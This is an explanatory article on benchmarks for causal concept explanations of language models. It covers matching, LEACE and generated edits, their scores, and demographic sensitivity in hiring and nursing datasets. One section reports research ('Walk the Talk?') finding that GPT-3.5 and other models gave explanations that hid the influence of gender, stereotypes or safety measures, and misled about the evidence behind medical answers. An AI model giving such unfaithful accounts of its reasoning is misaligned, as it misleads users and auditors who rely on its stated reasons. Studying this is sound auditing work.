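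Suppose the applicant is a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44, coded as 1 for race, 1 for age and 0 for gender. If the noise is 0.5 for education and 0.6 for experience, her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Her experience is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.4, which also rounds to 1, or 6 to 10 years. Changing her gender to 1 raises education to 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's. The higher education level raises experience to 1.7, which rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years. These are the two applicants from the earlier example.

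Toker and colleagues built three datasets with texts of a little over 300 words on average.

| Dataset | Texts | What the model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

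The graph for workplace violence follows a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the medical dataset, the arrows run the other way because the disease causes the symptoms. Adding dizziness to a post therefore doesn't change the disease, but it can change the model's diagnosis.

They audited five language models. They trained three of them, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen2.5, on 1,500 texts from each dataset, and gave the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, only instructions. The trained models' accuracy ranged from about 49% to 74%. The benchmark still works with inaccurate models, because a method should explain a bad model's behaviour as accurately as a good one's.

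The second text sometimes differs in more than the concept and its consequences. In a published pair of interviews, a male nurse becomes female and moves from psychiatry to intensive care, as the graph requires. But the nurse also loses the name James, answers the questions in a different order, and has trained as a practical nurse from the start, whereas James first trained as a registered nurse. Setting the temperature to zero makes these extra differences repeatable but doesn't remove them, so the measured effect includes any change they cause in the audited model's output. This distorts averages over many pairs less than it distorts individual effects. A useful control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite a text with all the concepts unchanged and measure how much the audited model's output changes.

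### The right order with the wrong sizes

Toker and colleagues score each method in two ways. Error distance is the average of the three errors from the restaurant benchmark, so zero is perfect. Order-faithfulness asks whether the method puts two concept changes in the right order. For each class that the model can predict, it compares the sign of

true effect of change 1 − true effect of change 2

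with the sign of the same difference between the estimates. The score is the share of classes in which the signs agree, averaged over pairs of changes and over texts. Random signs would agree about half the time.

Suppose that reducing an applicant's experience lowers the probability of "recommended" by 0.30, and changing the applicant from a man to a woman lowers it by 0.08. A method estimates these decreases as 0.10 and 0.02.

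| Change | True effect | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experience | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Man to woman | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Difference between the two | −0.22 | −0.08 | |

Both differences are negative, so the order is right and the method gets the maximum score for this class. An auditor who uses the estimates to decide which concept to examine first will choose correctly. Both estimates also have the correct sign, so the auditor will know whom the model disadvantages.

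The estimates can't support decisions that depend on the size of an effect. If the employer tolerates a gender effect of up to 0.05, the model passes on the estimate of 0.02 but fails on the true value of 0.08. Among 1,000 women, the estimate implies 20 lost recommendations, while the true number is 80. The auditor also can't tell how many times larger the effect of experience is than that of gender, because the estimated ratio is 5 and the true ratio is 3.75. No single correction factor would fix both estimates, since the method understates the gender effect by a factor of four and the experience effect by a factor of three. Comparing two models is also risky, because the method may understate the effects more in one than in the other.

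Order-faithfulness does not even guarantee the right signs. Estimates of +0.02 for experience and +0.10 for gender would also differ by −0.08 and receive a perfect score, although they imply that the model favours women. An auditor who relies on a method because of this score should check the signs separately.

### Concept removal and matching

The comparison covered several versions of matching. Each finds the three labelled texts most similar to the original among those with the new value of the concept, but the versions define similarity differently. The comparison also included counterfactual generation, in which the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the original text, and concept removal with LEACE.

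They ran LEACE only on disease detection, where removing a symptom has a clear meaning, and only on the three trained models. The table's first two result columns are averages over those three models. The last two cover all five models and all three datasets.

| Method | Error distance, diseases | Order-faithfulness, diseases | Error distance, all | Order-faithfulness, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
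| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untrained DeBERTa | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
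| Concept removal (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | – |

Here "untrained" means that DeBERTa had only its general pretraining. Even this crude form of matching did better than removal, which ranked the symptoms no better than guessing.

Holding everything else fixed can't explain much of this failure. Total and direct effects can differ only for light sensitivity and nasal congestion, because they are the only symptoms in the graph that affect another symptom, headache. The implementation may be part of the cause. Toker and colleagues describe calculating the removal from activations in the final layer but applying it at the embedding layer, where the model first turns words into vectors, and a concept need not have the same direction in both layers. The result is therefore good evidence against using LEACE this way, but weaker evidence against removing a concept in the layer where the auditor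 has located it.

The winning method probably did well partly because one of the audited models was nearly a copy of the model it uses to measure similarity. That model is a DeBERTa trained to predict the same labels as the audited models, one of which is also a DeBERTa trained for that purpose. The method's error was 0.16 for the audited DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, not far below the 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities.

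Matching is also narrower than an internal edit because it estimates how much the output would change, but not where in the network the change occurs. An auditor therefore can't use it to find or repair the units responsible.

Toker and colleagues also tested how well methods rank concepts by their average importance. They combined TCAV's concept directions with ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for the model's accuracy among the concepts. On average, this combination ordered fewer than half of the concept pairs correctly in each dataset, while matching with the task-trained model ordered 78% to 88% correctly. Some disagreement was likely because ConceptSHAP measures how much concepts contribute to accuracy rather than how far changing them moves the output. However, auditors often read such rankings as if they measured effects on the output.

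It is more surprising that generated edits did poorly, because earlier work had found them the best method on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they edit a review much as a crowdworker would. In their own datasets, an edit has to reproduce the consequences set by the causal model, which Gemini doesn't know. They gave Gemini a prompt that names the confounders and mediators, which they say worked best. But in their published comparison on CVs, another prompt had a slightly lower error, 0.54 instead of 0.57. Using that prompt would not have closed the gap with matching.

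### Sensitivity to gender, race and age

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs of texts to measure how much a concept changes each model's predictions. They add up the absolute changes in probability over all the classes and average the totals over the texts. They compare this average with the concept's effect on the correct label, which they calculate from the equations. The table shows the two models that they did not train on the data.

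| Dataset and concept | Effect on the correct label | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs, gender | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| CVs, race | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| CVs, age | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CVs, experience | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| CVs, certificates | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Interviews, gender | 1.27 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Interviews, race | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Interviews, age | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
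| Interviews, department | 1.23 | 1.20 | 0.23 |

The figures only partly support their conclusion that commercial models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is the only commercial model in the study. Gender in CVs does have little effect on its output, even though it was prompted to use demographic information. But certificates, which no developer would want it to ignore, have just as little effect, and in the interviews race affects its output more strongly than it affects the correct label. Llama 3.1's output in the interviews is only weakly affected by any concept, demographic or not.

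There is also little reason to expect either model to match the first column, because neither has seen data from the invented populations. Since these are total effects, a low figure for gender in CVs may mean only that GPT-4o gives little weight to the degrees that depend on gender. Karvonen and Marks found a racial gap in GPT-4o's hiring decisions, so these results do not show that it is unbiased in hiring.

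### Measured effects and stated reasons

An auditor can also compare a language model's explanations of its answers with measured effects. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. One was a 54-year-old man who is intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits and skills in more than 80% of cases and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

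To turn this comparison into a score, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept. The first is its measured effect. If *p*(*y*) is the share of trials with answer *y* before the change and *p*′(*y*) the share after it, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ *p*′(*y*) ln [*p*′(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

averaged over the concept's possible new values. It is zero if the answers stay the same. For the swap of genders, the older candidate's share rose from 0.26 to 0.70 and the younger one's fell from 0.74 to 0.30, which gives 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

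The second number is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. Suppose the effects of traits and age were 0.10 and 0.05, and the explanations cited traits 84% of the time, age 67% and gender never. The correlation would be −0.95, because gender has the largest effect but is never cited.

Three concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, and testing each question thousands of times would take a lot of compute. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that combines information across questions, on the assumption that related concepts, such as two demographic ones, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset.

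The method was applied to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some of the models' explanations hid the influence of stereotypes, and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

Another language model makes the edits, the same general approach that did poorly in the comparison by Toker and colleagues. That criticism applies only in part, because Matton and colleagues deliberately hold all other concepts fixed to measure direct effects. Direct effects are the better choice for checking a stated reason, since an explanation refers to the question as it was written. But nobody knows the true effects in this study, so an edit that accidentally changes something else would distort the faithfulness score without anyone noticing.

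### Effects that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model shows the concepts it uses to calculate its answer, and these can mislead in a similar way. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* using mediation analysis, a technique from economics and medicine that divides an effect among the pathways that transmit it. They swapped the representation of one concept at a time between matched inputs and measured how much the output changed.

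In a task in which one simulated aircraft follows another, an existing concept-based network identified manoeuvres such as "climb" with over 90% accuracy, but only 50.0% of the effect on the controls passed through the concepts that were present. Spreading the effect evenly over all four concepts would give the same share, because two of them are always present. A new design raised the share to 88.1%, and to 94.5% when the researchers also trained the network to make present concepts drive its output.

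Rountree and colleagues treat any effect of an absent concept as a fault. This is reasonable for mutually exclusive manoeuvres, but the absence of stripes is a good reason to classify an animal as a horse. They also analyse only the step from the concepts to the output. They leave effects in the process that generates the data, the subject of the other benchmarks, to future work.

### Invented graphs and real use

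A language model wrote the texts in the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, and researchers made up the equations, so a method that does well on the benchmark might do badly on real applications. For example, the CV equations treat race as a scale from 0 to 3 and add it to age and gender to determine education, which doesn't reflect how people get degrees.

Toker and colleagues reply that the graph does not have to be true, because they are testing whether a method correctly describes the audited model. The model produces an output for each generated text whether or not such an applicant exists. The researchers need to be able to change a concept precisely and know what follows from the change. They add that language models write a growing share of real text.

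Thirteen people also checked samples of the texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the texts 4.85 on average for fluency and 4.44 for how plausibly the second text came from the same person in a parallel world. They could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the CVs. If a value is missing from the text, changing it may have no effect on any model, so some of the reference effects for CVs may be too small.

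The reply is convincing for direct effects, but the total effects in this benchmark depend on the equations that generate the data as well as on the model. The model in the first example ignores gender, and its total gender effect of 0.25 comes entirely from the equation that links gender to education. Removing that link would reduce the effect to zero without changing the model. A hospital or employer that wants to know the total effect among its own patients or applicants needs a causal graph that describes them.

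The reply also doesn't show that the methods would rank the same way elsewhere. The ranking already depends on the benchmark, since generated edits beat matching on the restaurant reviews but lost to it on all three newer datasets. Matching may also benefit from artificial data in which every concept takes one of two to four values and the same language model wrote all the candidate texts.

Auditors seldom know the true graph. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) stresses that an explanation holds only under the causal assumptions behind it, and that people who read it under different assumptions will misunderstand it. The paper proposes calculating the answer under every causal model compatible with the data and reporting the range. In the hiring example, an auditor who didn't know whether gender affects education would report an effect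 of gender between 0 and 0.25.
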